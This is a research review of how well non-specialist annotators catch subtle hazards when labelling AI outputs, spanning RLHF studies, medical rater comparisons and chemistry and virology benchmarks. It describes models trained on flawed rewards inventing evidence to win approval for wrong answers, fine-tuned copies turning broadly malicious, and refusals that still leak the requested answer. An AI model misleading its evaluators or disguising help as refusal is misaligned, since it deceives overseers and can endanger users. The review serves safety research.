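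More data of the same kind would not solve this. Two annotators who make their mistakes independently will agree on 58 per cent of items whether each is right 70 per cent of the time or only 30 per cent. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) points out more generally that any set of reliabilities produces the same pattern of answers as the set in which each annotator's rates of right and wrong answers are swapped. To choose between the two, the paper assumes that annotators are reliable on average. That is reasonable for a whole data set, but it can be false for the subtle hazards within it.

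These methods work better when annotators guess than when they all miss the same hazard. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) cites a finding that majority voting is little better than a random guess when a crowd has few experts and many spammers, whose answers carry no information. Spammers agree with one another only by chance, so these methods can identify a few experts by their consistent agreement. But people who have never heard of botulism in garlic oil also agree with one another, and a method that rewards agreement will rate them highly. Checking annotators against expert labels avoids this only if the expert-labeled examples include the kind of hazard the annotators miss.

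### Inconsistent annotators and reworded prompts

Another way to clean up labels without experts is to remove annotators who contradict themselves. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects judgements of harm, using the PluriHarms data set, in which the same people rated every item.

Li, Mire and colleagues had built the data set in *PLURIHARMS* (2026) to study disagreement. They used a language model to write 62,612 prompts, ranging from benign to clearly harmful, and an algorithm to select 150 of them, most of them borderline. They then recruited 100 people in the United States through the study-recruitment website Prolific, at 15 dollars an hour. Each person rated all 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Prompts got higher ratings if they involved direct dangers, such as crime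 or harm to children, and lower ones if the harm was indirect or institutional. The researchers recorded participants' education level, politics and values, among other traits, but their analysis did not cover training in the subjects of the prompts.

To find inconsistent annotators, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme compared with a random selection of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistent ones tended to be more permissive and did not just add random noise. Filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

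The effect appears to be smaller than the published percentage. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote, with a rating of 50 as the cut-off. Compared with draws from the whole group, 17 verdicts flipped when they drew only from the consistent half, and 11 flipped when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The total is 28 of the 150 prompts, which is close to the published percentage. If the published figure is that total, removing the inconsistent annotators accounts for only 17 of the flips, or 11 per cent of the prompts.

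The measure could also count someone as inconsistent for carefully separating mild prompts from severe ones within a theme, because Li and colleagues deliberately varied how harmful the prompts were. No specialists rated the prompts, so nobody can tell whether the flipped verdicts were corrections or new mistakes.

The experiment on wording is closer to the problem of subtle hazards. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words. Two were technical, one about a nuclear reactor and one about software security. On these, 24 and 22 per cent of annotators gave the two versions ratings more than 30 points apart. One annotator rated one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0. On the third pair, about the education of bank executives, only 5 per cent of annotators gave ratings that far apart.

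People who don't understand a technical request may well judge it by its most alarming words, and these results fit that explanation. But the results cover only three pairs, and a single researcher judged them equivalent. The question about bank executives was also plainly harmless, with an average rating of 6, which left little room for disagreement. People can also be inconsistent when the subject isn't technical. In another data set, one annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

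The average rating fell by 15 points between the two versions of the reactor request, but it moved by only one point for the software request, because individual ratings changed in both directions. Averaging can cancel out changes in opposite directions, but not the shift on the reactor request, where the different wording made the whole group more lenient.

### Training a model to win approval

During training, the model learns to produce whatever scores well, so the responses annotators read change, and their mistakes can change too. The discussion so far has treated those mistakes as fixed. Wen and colleagues measured the effect of this training on two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and a person had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program and a student had ten minutes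 to test it.

The researchers used two different reward models for the reading task. They trained one on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots' answers. For programming, they had noticed that people mostly ran a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. After training, people approved the models' answers more often in all three cases, although the answers were hardly any more likely to be correct:

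| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first reading experiment, people caught 59 per cent of the model's wrong answers before its training and 35 per cent afterwards, so their accuracy on these answers fell from above Condorcet's threshold to below it. If five such people had voted independently, the majority would have caught about 67 per cent of the wrong answers before training and 23 per cent afterwards. A developer might find that voting works on an early version of a model and not realise that it has stopped working on a later one.

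The trained models had become better at arguing for wrong answers. They invented more convincing evidence, contradicted themselves less often and made subtler errors of reasoning. Their programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test that the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort does not explain the missed errors. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved, and people missed the models' remaining mistakes far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

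The models were small even for 2024, and the labels were about correctness, not safety. People also had little time to read the passage, and would presumably have caught more with an hour. But an annotator who doesn't know about a hazard may gain much less from extra time. A chatbot trained on such an annotator's labels could plausibly learn to give dangerous answers that look safe, but the experiment did not test this.

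### Fine-tuning on subtly wrong advice

Bad training examples may also affect a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Earlier researchers found that fine-tuning GPT-4o (training the finished model further on a small set of examples) to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether bad advice has the same effect.

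They chose eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each area, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. An obviously wrong answer might tell someone never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong answers had more technical detail and were harder to spot. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set, then asked the copies 44 questions designed to bring out bad behaviour. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or encouraged something illegal or unethical.

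The copies trained on correct answers behaved well. Those trained on wrong answers misbehaved in every area, and one trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice also had this broad effect, and it caused slightly more misbehaviour than obviously wrong advice. The difference may come partly from the scoring, because copies trained on obviously wrong advice more often gave absurd answers, which the researchers classed as incoherent.

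In a second experiment, which was more like training on faulty labels, the researchers let OpenAI's o3-mini write its own answers instead of copying wrong ones, and used a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model again began to misbehave more widely. The researchers think that wrong answers strengthen a character the model learned from its original training text, one that gives bad advice and misbehaves in other ways. In GPT-4o, they found an internal feature that was most active on the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned copies behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies similar tests to four open models, using medical, legal and security data.

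These experiments used far more bad data than missed hazards would normally supply. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice, mild misbehaviour appeared once 25 per cent of the answers were wrong, and for code it took 75 per cent. In the example of 10,000 responses, a majority of five annotators would pass 84 hazards, which is less than 1 per cent of the data. The researchers warn that 25 per cent is not a lower limit, since other studies have altered models' behaviour with much smaller shares of bad data. They also found that the troublesome feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the answers were wrong, before their tests detected any misbehaviour. But about 120 examples of secure code were enough to restore almost normal behaviour in a model that had learned to misbehave from insecure code.

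The wrong answers also came from GPT-4o, which had been prompted to answer incorrectly and so could presumably detect that the advice was bad. If the proposed explanation is right, a hazard that the model does not detect might not strengthen the same character. Training on the dangerous advice could still teach the model to repeat it, without making the model malicious in general.

Wang and colleagues call their set-up artificial, and mention poor training data and weak supervision only as ways the effect could arise in practice. To measure how missed hazards affect a deployed chatbot, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same responses, one with crowd annotators' labels and one with domain experts' labels, and have specialists compare the advice each copy gives. Neither the OpenAI experiments nor those of Wen and colleagues included that comparison.

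## Medicine: lay raters compared with physicians

Medical researchers have come closest to making such a comparison. Several groups have shown the same answers to physicians and to people without medical training, but none then trained a model on the two sets of judgements.

### Lay ratings of accurate and inaccurate answers

*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 100 people each. Their 2024 preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, gives the details. The researchers took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a website where patients ask registered physicians questions, and had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, answer the same questions.

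Four physicians from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco then said whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers classed an answer as high accuracy if no more than two physicians chose "maybe" and none chose "no", and as low accuracy if most chose "maybe" or "no". They classed 56 per cent of the answers as high accuracy and 44 per cent as low accuracy.

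One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a tube that draws the air out. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A lay reader could easily mistake this answer for ordinary medical caution.

The researchers selected 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy GPT-3 answers and 30 low-accuracy ones, and showed each participant ten of the 90 at random. In the first experiment, people had to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and were about as confident when they were wrong. In the second, people who did not know the source rated the answers themselves:

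| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy GPT-3 | Low-accuracy GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness, out of 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness, out of 5 | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice, out of 5 | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The high-accuracy answers did significantly better than the doctors' on the first three measures. The low-accuracy answers did not differ significantly from the doctors' on any of the four.

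The doctors' answers are an odd standard for comparison, however. Some of them read like hurried notes, with spelling mistakes and broken sentences, and participants found them harder to understand than GPT-3's. Comparing GPT-3's better and worse answers is more useful. Participants rejected 13 per cent of the low-accuracy answers as invalid and 5 per cent of the high-accuracy ones, so they could tell them apart a little. But if five people voted independently, each with a 13 per cent chance of rejecting a low-accuracy answer, the majority would reject only about 2 per cent of such answers.

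The low-accuracy answers were also not necessarily dangerous. An answer could be in that group with one "yes" and three "maybes", and the physicians rated accuracy, completeness and strength, but not harm. Shekar and colleagues describe some of the advice as potentially harmful, but they did not measure how much of it was.

### How the stated source changed the ratings

The four physicians knew they were judging an AI's answers. To test whether this affected their ratings, the researchers asked three of them to rate the doctors' answers too, and gave both sets of answers to six other physicians without revealing who had written them. The physicians who knew the source rated GPT-3's answers significantly lower than the doctors' on accuracy, strength and completeness, while the other six rated the two about equally on all three.

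The two groups contained different people, so some of the difference may come from the individual raters. But both groups rated both kinds of answer, and the gap between the ratings of GPT-3's answers and the doctors' answers depended strongly on whether the raters knew the source. This weakens the main result somewhat, because the researchers sorted GPT-3's answers using the ratings of physicians who knew the source. Those physicians may have rated some answers as inaccurate partly because they distrusted AI, so a lay participant who accepted an answer from the low-accuracy set wasn't necessarily wrong.

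In the third experiment, the researchers told lay participants that the answers came from a doctor, from an AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of the real source. The stated source made little difference to most ratings, but participants trusted GPT-3's high-accuracy answers more when they believed a doctor had written them. The doctor label did not increase trust in the low-accuracy answers.

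### Patients and physicians on the same answers

*Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's replies to 100 patients' questions from a German website with those of the site's medical experts. Sixty-four patients rated how empathetic each reply was and whether it would have helped them. Fifteen specialist physicians, three for each of five fields, answered the same two questions. Only the physicians also rated whether the reply was correct and said whether it contained potentially harmful advice.

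Sixteen of GPT-4's 100 replies were flagged as potentially harmful by at least one specialist. The patients rated these 16 as highly as the other 84. Most of the flags concerned too much or too little treatment or testing, or a failure to tell the patient enough. Spotting one of the problems required knowing that gallstones larger than three centimetres are more likely to lead to cancer. Armbruster and colleagues conclude that patients cannot recognise such dangers for themselves. That may be true, but the patients had no chance to say that a reply was dangerous. A patient could have had doubts about a reply and still thought it would help.

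The physicians gave the flagged replies lower marks for usefulness and correctness, but the same people did both the flagging and the marking, so lower marks were almost certain. They also seldom agreed about harm. Only one of the three specialists flagged 15 of the 16 flagged replies, so a majority vote would have passed all but one. They flagged the human experts' replies more often than the chatbot's, in about 17 per cent of ratings compared with 5 or 6 per cent.

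Lay readers don't always trust a chatbot's medical answers too much. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer patients' messages from 4,257 real text consultations between cancer patients and their doctors in China. They then showed both GPT-4's and the doctors' answers to three oncologists and 20 people in treatment for cancer. On questions about symptoms and test results, the 20 patients trusted GPT-4 and the doctors about equally. On treatment decisions, they rated 93 per cent of the doctors' answers as at least moderately trustworthy, but only 51 per cent of GPT-4's.

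The oncologists had far fewer doubts than the patients about the chatbot's treatment advice. They judged 97 per cent of those answers safe, compared with 99 per cent of the doctors'. Even if every answer they doubted was among the 933 that the patients distrusted, the oncologists considered at least 94 per cent of those 933 safe. A developer that treated the patients' distrust as a safety label would have thrown out nearly half of the chatbot's treatment advice, almost all of it needlessly.

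These patients had all consulted oncologists by text before, which may have made them harder to please than the public. They also found the chatbot less empathetic than the doctors on treatment questions, while the oncologists found it more empathetic. The patients' low trust may therefore have had as much to do with the chatbot's tone as with its medical content.

The three studies put different questions to the two groups:

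| Study | Lay participants rated | Physicians rated |
|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues | Validity, trust, completeness, what they would do next | Accuracy, completeness, strength |
| Armbruster and colleagues | Empathy, usefulness | Empathy, usefulness, correctness, potential harm |
| Bai and colleagues | Completeness, trust, empathy | Completeness, accuracy, safety, empathy |

None of these studies asked lay participants whether an answer could hurt someone, which is what a safety label records. Other studies of harm had no lay participants. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* (Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues, 2025), physicians judged answers to 50 questions about cancer radiotherapy. They considered 16 per cent of the model's answers potentially harmful, compared with 13 per cent of those written by senior specialists. The harm ratings in the NOHARM benchmark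 also came only from physicians.

### Accuracy, tone and disclaimers

Lay readers notice more when the errors are plainer. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people fifteen short chatbot conversations about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's fever. Ten gave accurate advice and five gave inaccurate advice. Across the five inaccurate conversations, participants disagreed that the advice was accurate 58 per cent of the time, agreed 23 per cent of the time and were otherwise neutral. They rejected the accurate advice 14 per cent of the time.

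The catch rate of 58 per cent is far higher than the 13 per cent in the GPT-3 experiment, probably largely because the errors were of a different kind. An AI service wrote these conversations on request, and some of the advice is blatantly bad. One reply told the user to ignore heartburn because it is "never dangerous", and only 11 per cent of participants accepted it. Another attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration, and 36 per cent accepted it. Eye strain is a common cause of headaches, so to spot the error a reader would need to know when disturbed vision points to something worse.

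The researchers also looked at tone. Some replies used confident wording and others tentative wording, but participants generally judged both to be confident. More people accepted the two inaccurate replies with tentative wording (27 and 36 per cent) than accepted the three with confident wording (11 to 22 per cent). Each reply was about a different complaint, so the difference may have had nothing to do with tone.

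Disclaimers had no consistent effect either. The share of participants who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50 to 89 per cent for replies with a disclaimer and from 41 to 89 per cent for those without.

Denecke and Gabarron describe their work as an exploratory survey, and it can't establish the effects of tone or disclaimers. They did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, all participants saw the conversations in the same order, and the disclaimers differed in wording. Participants reported what they would do in an imagined situation. The researchers also judged which advice was accurate without asking a clinician, though this hardly matters for the advice to ignore heartburn.

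### HealthBench: writing physicians' knowledge into criteria

Physicians can write down the things lay readers may miss because they don't know to look for them. OpenAI's 2025 benchmark HealthBench uses this approach on a large scale. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes HealthBench, describes how OpenAI built it. A language model generated most of the conversations from material that physicians had listed, and OpenAI filtered them for relevance and realism. Then 262 physicians from 60 countries, covering 26 specialties, wrote a separate rubric for each conversation.

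Each criterion in a rubric is worth between −10 and +10 points. For a question about a baby's fever, for example, a rubric might give 8 points for asking the baby's age and 10 for explaining when to seek urgent care, and subtract 9 for saying that fevers are always harmless. A reply that gave only sensible advice about fluids would look fine to most readers but would score 0 out of 18. Even a lay annotator could catch these omissions with the rubric.

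The physicians also settled on 34 criteria that several of them had validated. These "consensus criteria" cover especially important behaviour, such as recognising an emergency. OpenAI used them to test how consistently people apply a rubric, by having physicians record whether a response met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgements, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 pairs of response and criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of the pairs.

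Physicians disagreed most when the user had left something out. They split on 13 per cent of pairs when the conversation contained no significant uncertainty, and on the same share when the medicine itself was uncertain. The figure rose to 28 per cent when the question was ambiguous or lacked information that the user could have supplied. Physicians also split on 26 per cent of pairs for criteria about referring emergencies, where mistakes are among the most serious. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in their verdicts, so replacing a few unusually strict or lenient graders would have changed little. Nearly all the pairs had exactly two graders, which left most disagreements without a majority to settle them.

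### Model graders

Physicians wrote the rubrics, but a model grader, GPT-4.1, did the routine scoring, judging each criterion "met" or "not met". OpenAI compared its verdicts with the physicians' using macro F1. The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that the physician agrees with and the share of the physician's "met" verdicts that the grader matches. Macro F1 averages this with the equivalent score for "not met", so the less common verdict counts just as much. About 77 per cent of the physicians' verdicts were "met", so a grader that always chose "met" would agree with them that often but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

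GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, the physicians' agreement with one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the conversation's theme. In later checks, other models scored close to the same level. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on medical language models, reports 0.698 for the open model Gemma-4-31B and 0.672 for the physicians on the same data. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, reports a higher score for the physicians (0.728) than for the model graders (0.667 to 0.674) on a small subset of 52 conversations.

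So a model with a rubric applies these criteria about as consistently as a physician does. This is useful to a developer who cannot afford physicians for every response, but the test covered only the 34 shared criteria, not the far more numerous ones written for a single conversation. It also measured only how well a grader applies existing criteria. If no physician who wrote a rubric anticipated a danger, a model can follow the rubric perfectly and still give full marks to a response that contains that danger.

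Scores also depend on the grader. *MeditronFO* regraded a model that OpenAI had already tested, and its score on the consensus criteria was 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's result. The paper therefore avoids comparing its scores with published ones.

### Successors and scores

HealthBench scores rose from 0.32 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 0.60 for o3 the following spring, according to The Decoder's 2025 news report *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. By then, OpenAI's models were also scoring higher than physicians who wrote their own replies. OpenAI cautioned that doctors don't usually write chat-style answers, so the comparison may favour the models.

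In April 2026 the company released *HealthBench Professional*, which uses conversations that physicians had with its product ChatGPT for Clinicians. Three or more physicians wrote and repeatedly revised each rubric. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores at its launch, before the models of late 2026 came out:

| | Score |
|---|---|
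| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians, with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

Physicians score below most of these models on criteria that physicians wrote, possibly because several people revising a rubric together can include more than any one of them would put in a single reply, and a long, thorough answer will meet more of the criteria. Similarly, a physician who labels a response after reading it once, without a rubric, could well overlook something that the group remembered to write down.

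Researchers in other countries have built similar benchmarks, and agreement among physicians has been mixed. For *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians judged the same 911 items, with a kappa of 0.51. Their overall scores for each conversation differed by an average of 0.235, where the maximum is 1. The score for a single conversation is therefore quite unreliable, though much of the difference will even out over hundreds of conversations.

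In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, two groups of physicians made the same 82,500 decisions, and their agreement depended on which model had written the answers. Macro F1 fell below 0.6 in 29 per cent of the cases answered by Claude Opus 4.6, but in only 5 to 7 per cent of those answered by the three models that produced the most agreement. A single agreement figure for a whole benchmark may not show such differences between models.

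### Patients and working annotators

The lay participants in these studies were patients, or people imagining themselves as patients, so their results may understate how well annotators would do. Annotators have guidelines and practice, may be free to look things up, and know they are supposed to look for harm. Armbruster's patients might have flagged a few of the 16 replies if anyone had asked them about danger. Participants in the survey on tone, who had to say whether the advice was accurate, caught most of the plain errors, and trained annotators would probably do at least as well on errors of that kind.

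It is less clear that they would do better on the gallstones, because practice with a labelling guideline does not teach anyone which gallstones are dangerous. Even a medical degree may not be enough. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) had three physicians review answers to 70 questions that hospital staff had sent to a drug information service in Hannover. Two of the physicians had one and four years' experience, and the third was a clinical pharmacologist with 23. They reported factual errors in 46, 33 and 56 per cent of ChatGPT's answers respectively. The pharmacologist found errors in 17 per cent of the answers written by the service's own physicians, while the other two found them in 6 and 7 per cent.

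Three reviewers are too few to show much about the effect of experience, and the least experienced of them found more of ChatGPT's errors than the second did. No one independently checked which of the reported errors were real. All three preferred the human answer at least 97 per cent of the time, but they agreed poorly on which answers contained errors (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49). Annotators who compare two responses might likewise pick the better one reliably without being able to say whether either is safe. The reviewers could nearly always tell which answer came from ChatGPT, though, which may have made choosing easier.

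To test the objection directly, researchers would have to recruit professional data labelers and let them work with their usual guidelines, time limits and tools. Physicians in the relevant specialty would judge the same responses, and both groups would answer the same question about harm without knowing who wrote each response. A separate panel of specialists would have to supply the gold labels, because physicians who help set the correct answers will appear to do well against them. The researchers would also have to record which hazards each annotator missed, since a catch rate alone doesn't show whether a second annotator would have caught the hazards the first one missed.

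Researchers would need roughly 100 hazardous replies to estimate the annotators' catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. In Armbruster's study, 16 replies in 100 drew a flag from at least one specialist, so about 600 replies would be enough if one flag made a reply count as hazardous. Only one reply in 100 drew flags from two of the three specialists. If two flags were required, the panel would have to read about 10,000 replies and make 30,000 judgements, though the rate behind these figures is only a rough guide. Researchers could avoid most of this work by planting errors in otherwise sound answers, but they would then have to show that the planted errors are as hard to notice as the ones models make by themselves.

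## Microbiology and chemistry: what specialists see that others miss

A bad medical answer mostly endangers the patient who follows it. A bad answer about microbiology or chemistry may lead a well-meaning student into an accident, and an accurate one may help someone who wants to hurt other people. To label such an answer, an annotator has to judge whether its technical content is correct and whether that content, if correct, could help someone cause harm.

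An error in a text can raise one risk while lowering another. A student who follows a laboratory procedure with a wrong temperature may be injured, but the same error may make the procedure useless to an attacker. The annotator therefore has to find the error and also consider what somebody could do with the text.

Annotators without training in microbiology or chemistry may label a page of confident nonsense about a frightening subject "harmful", even though nobody could use it. They may also mark a dull sentence as safe when it supplies the one detail a competent person was missing.

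### Fluent chemistry and correct chemistry

An early chemistry project shows how differently a specialist and a non-specialist judge can mark the same answers. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, introduced ChemCrow, a system that lets GPT-4 use 18 tools such as literature search and reaction-planning software. They gave a series of chemistry tasks to ChemCrow and to GPT-4 without the tools. Expert chemists scored the answers for correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and how fully they completed the task. GPT-4 served as the non-specialist judge, marking the answers in the role of a teacher.

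The chemists gave ChemCrow higher scores on all three measures. GPT-4 without tools did better only on easier tasks, where it could draw on answers memorised in training. On harder tasks it regularly got facts wrong. The model judge still rated GPT-4 without tools higher on average, usually because its answers were fluent and seemed complete.

Bran and colleagues concluded that a model without the knowledge to answer a question also lacks the knowledge to mark the answers. That is too strong as a general rule, since a judge with a specialist's rubric can mark answers it could not have written, but this judge had no rubric. Its instructions also differed from the chemists'. It was told to grade whether an answer addressed the task and whether the reasoning was right, with no separate mark for correct chemistry. This difference may explain some of the disagreement.

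The preprint dates from 2023 and the published paper from 2024, so the result doesn't show how well the leading models of late 2026 grade chemistry answers. It still clearly shows a mistake that a crowd annotator could make, because no one noticed the errors until someone who knew the chemistry inspected the answers closely.

### Recognising a laboratory hazard

The ChemCrow chemists judged quality, not danger. In *LabSafety Bench*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models on laboratory accidents. They had reason to think people would act on the answers. In a survey at the University of Notre Dame, more than 10 per cent of graduate researchers said they regularly used language models to design experiments, and more than 30 per cent at least moderately trusted the suggestions.

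The first part of the test has 765 multiple-choice questions based on US workplace-safety rules. GPT-4o scored highest on the 632 that need no image, with 87 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. In the second part, the models read descriptions of realistic laboratory situations and had to list the hazards themselves. No model listed more than 70 per cent of the hazards in the reference answers.

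The two scores measure different things, so the gap between them is only a rough guide, but it has a plausible explanation. A multiple-choice question names the possible dangers, while a model that writes its own list must think of them itself. An annotator reading a chatbot's procedure must do the same. On average, the models covered 70 per cent of the most common hazards, but only 53 per cent of the ways someone might carry out the work improperly.

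The small GPT-4o-mini scored highest on listing hazards, at 68 per cent. It wrote longer lists, which gave it more chances to match the reference answer. When Zhou and colleagues required exactly three, five or ten hazards, the larger GPT-4o overtook it. Scoring hazard lists without fixing their length rewards a model for mentioning everything, though a reader may overlook the one serious danger in a long list of minor ones.

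Some wrong answers would be hard for an untrained reader to fault. One question was about pairs of chemicals that are more poisonous together than their separate effects would suggest. GPT-4o picked two that cause similar damage, reasoning that similar poisons must reinforce each other, but their effects only add up. Rejecting this plausible argument takes some knowledge of toxicology. The most common fault across the models, though, was focusing on a hazard that seemed especially serious and neglecting others in the same situation.

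Hints written by GPT-4o helped the weakest models most. Vicuna 13B, a small open model, gained 23 percentage points, while the strongest models gained little or even scored lower. Inexperienced annotators might benefit from good guidelines in the same way, although this part of the study tested only models. Giving models documents to consult was less successful and often lowered their scores. All the leading models in the study date from early 2025 or before, so current systems may do much better.

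### Virology questions that virologists get wrong

Biology tests show how narrow even specialists' knowledge can be. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that models had scored almost perfectly on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. An exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its questions cover practical laboratory skills, such as working out why an experiment failed, and include knowledge that virologists learn in the lab rather than from books. The test leaves out overtly hazardous material.

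*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. Over that period, the top score on the test's text-only questions rose more than fourfold, and OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as expert virologists. In April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 per cent on the full test, which includes questions with images. No specialist who had taken the test had scored as high, although specialists often answer only some of the questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already passed the same mark.

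Models that anyone can download have also overtaken the specialists. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, compares 13 of them on the text-only questions from a revised version of the virology test and on three of SecureBio's other biology tests:

| Test | Text-only questions | Specialists | Best of 13 open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (revised) | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% |
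| Work with dangerous human pathogens | 100 | median below 31% | 61.0% |
| General molecular biology | 200 | median below 33% | 59.3% |
| Rare, advanced biology | 96 | mean below 14% | 47.9% |

The specialists' scores are low partly because the marking is strict. Each question in the first three tests has at least four statements, and questions in the virology test can have as many as ten. An answer counts only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Suppose a question has six statements and a person judges each one independently, with the same chance p of being right. The chance of a fully correct answer is then p⁶. A virologist who judges about 77 per cent of statements correctly would score 21 per cent, and a model that judges about 91 per cent correctly would score 56 per cent. Someone who guessed would score 1.6 per cent. So the specialists are probably right about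 most individual statements, but they often get at least one wrong.

The correct safety label for a long technical answer may depend on just one of its dozen statements. If virologists often misjudge at least one statement in a set about their own field, a general annotator is unlikely to do better. The GPQA results suggest that half an hour of searching would not bring the annotator up to a specialist's level.

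Answering test questions, which have correct answers, still differs from labelling, which may depend on a policy. More importantly, the virology test is about whether technical statements are true. A virologist could score highly on it and still have no settled view on which true statements a chatbot should withhold from the public. A model's high score likewise does not show that it would label text well.

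### Refusals that contain the answer

SecureBio also tested GPT-5.5's refusals. Three of its biologists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours talking to two pre-release versions. They found the refusals fairly robust. The models usually recognised high-risk questions and gave only brief, general replies.

However, some apparent refusals were incomplete. In tests where the model used software tools for biological design tasks, it sometimes declined a request but offered a safer-sounding alternative that included correct answers to the original question. In one task, every attempt contained a refusal, yet the model still scored above zero. SecureBio's staff could see this because they knew what a correct answer looked like.

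Many annotators would label such a reply safe because it opens with a refusal, mentions the risk and suggests an alternative that sounds harmless. To notice the problem, they must recognise that the alternative answers the question the model has just declined.

Annotators can also make the reverse mistake of underrating a hazard. SecureBio's biologists concluded that the models' general guidance would probably do little for a novice but might help an experienced person plan research. A label of "too vague to be harmful" may therefore be right for one user and wrong for another, and an annotator needs some idea of what an experienced person would still need to know to judge which applies.

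### Sorting requests before anyone answers them

Scarce specialists can sort requests in advance. SecureBio's experts did this for BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts, marking 398 that a model should refuse and 144 that it should answer. The first group includes 149 requests about legitimate research that somebody could exploit. The second includes safe questions on sensitive topics, to catch models that refuse too readily. SecureBio intends the set to guide both refusals and data filtering, which means removing hazardous text before a model learns from it.

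Reflection AI ran the same 13 open models on these prompts. Its own model, Beam, refused 65 per cent of the requests it should have refused. Two others refused 77 and 61 per cent, and the remaining ten refused 36 per cent or less. All 13 answered at least 97 per cent of the requests they should have answered. By SecureBio's standard, these models erred much more often by answering too much than by refusing too much.

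The scoring leaves out the first of the specialist's two judgements. A jury of three models recorded only whether each response was a refusal. Any substantive reply counted as an answer, so a model that gave wrong information got the same mark as one that gave real help. Scoring this way is simple and consistent, because a reader can often recognise a refusal without knowing any biology.

A high score also shows only that a model agrees with how SecureBio sorted the questions. The policy is meant for general users, but a virologist at a hospital might want answers to some of the 149 research questions. A second group of biologists might draw the line elsewhere, and the score would not show that.

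Filtering training data raises the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Beam's developers trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, far too many for biologists to read more than a tiny sample. The developers used automated filters to remove personal data, sexual content and other material, and they plan to add filters for specific harms. Any specialist knowledge in such a filter must come from a small number of labelled examples or from written rules.

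### Taking the hazards from regulations

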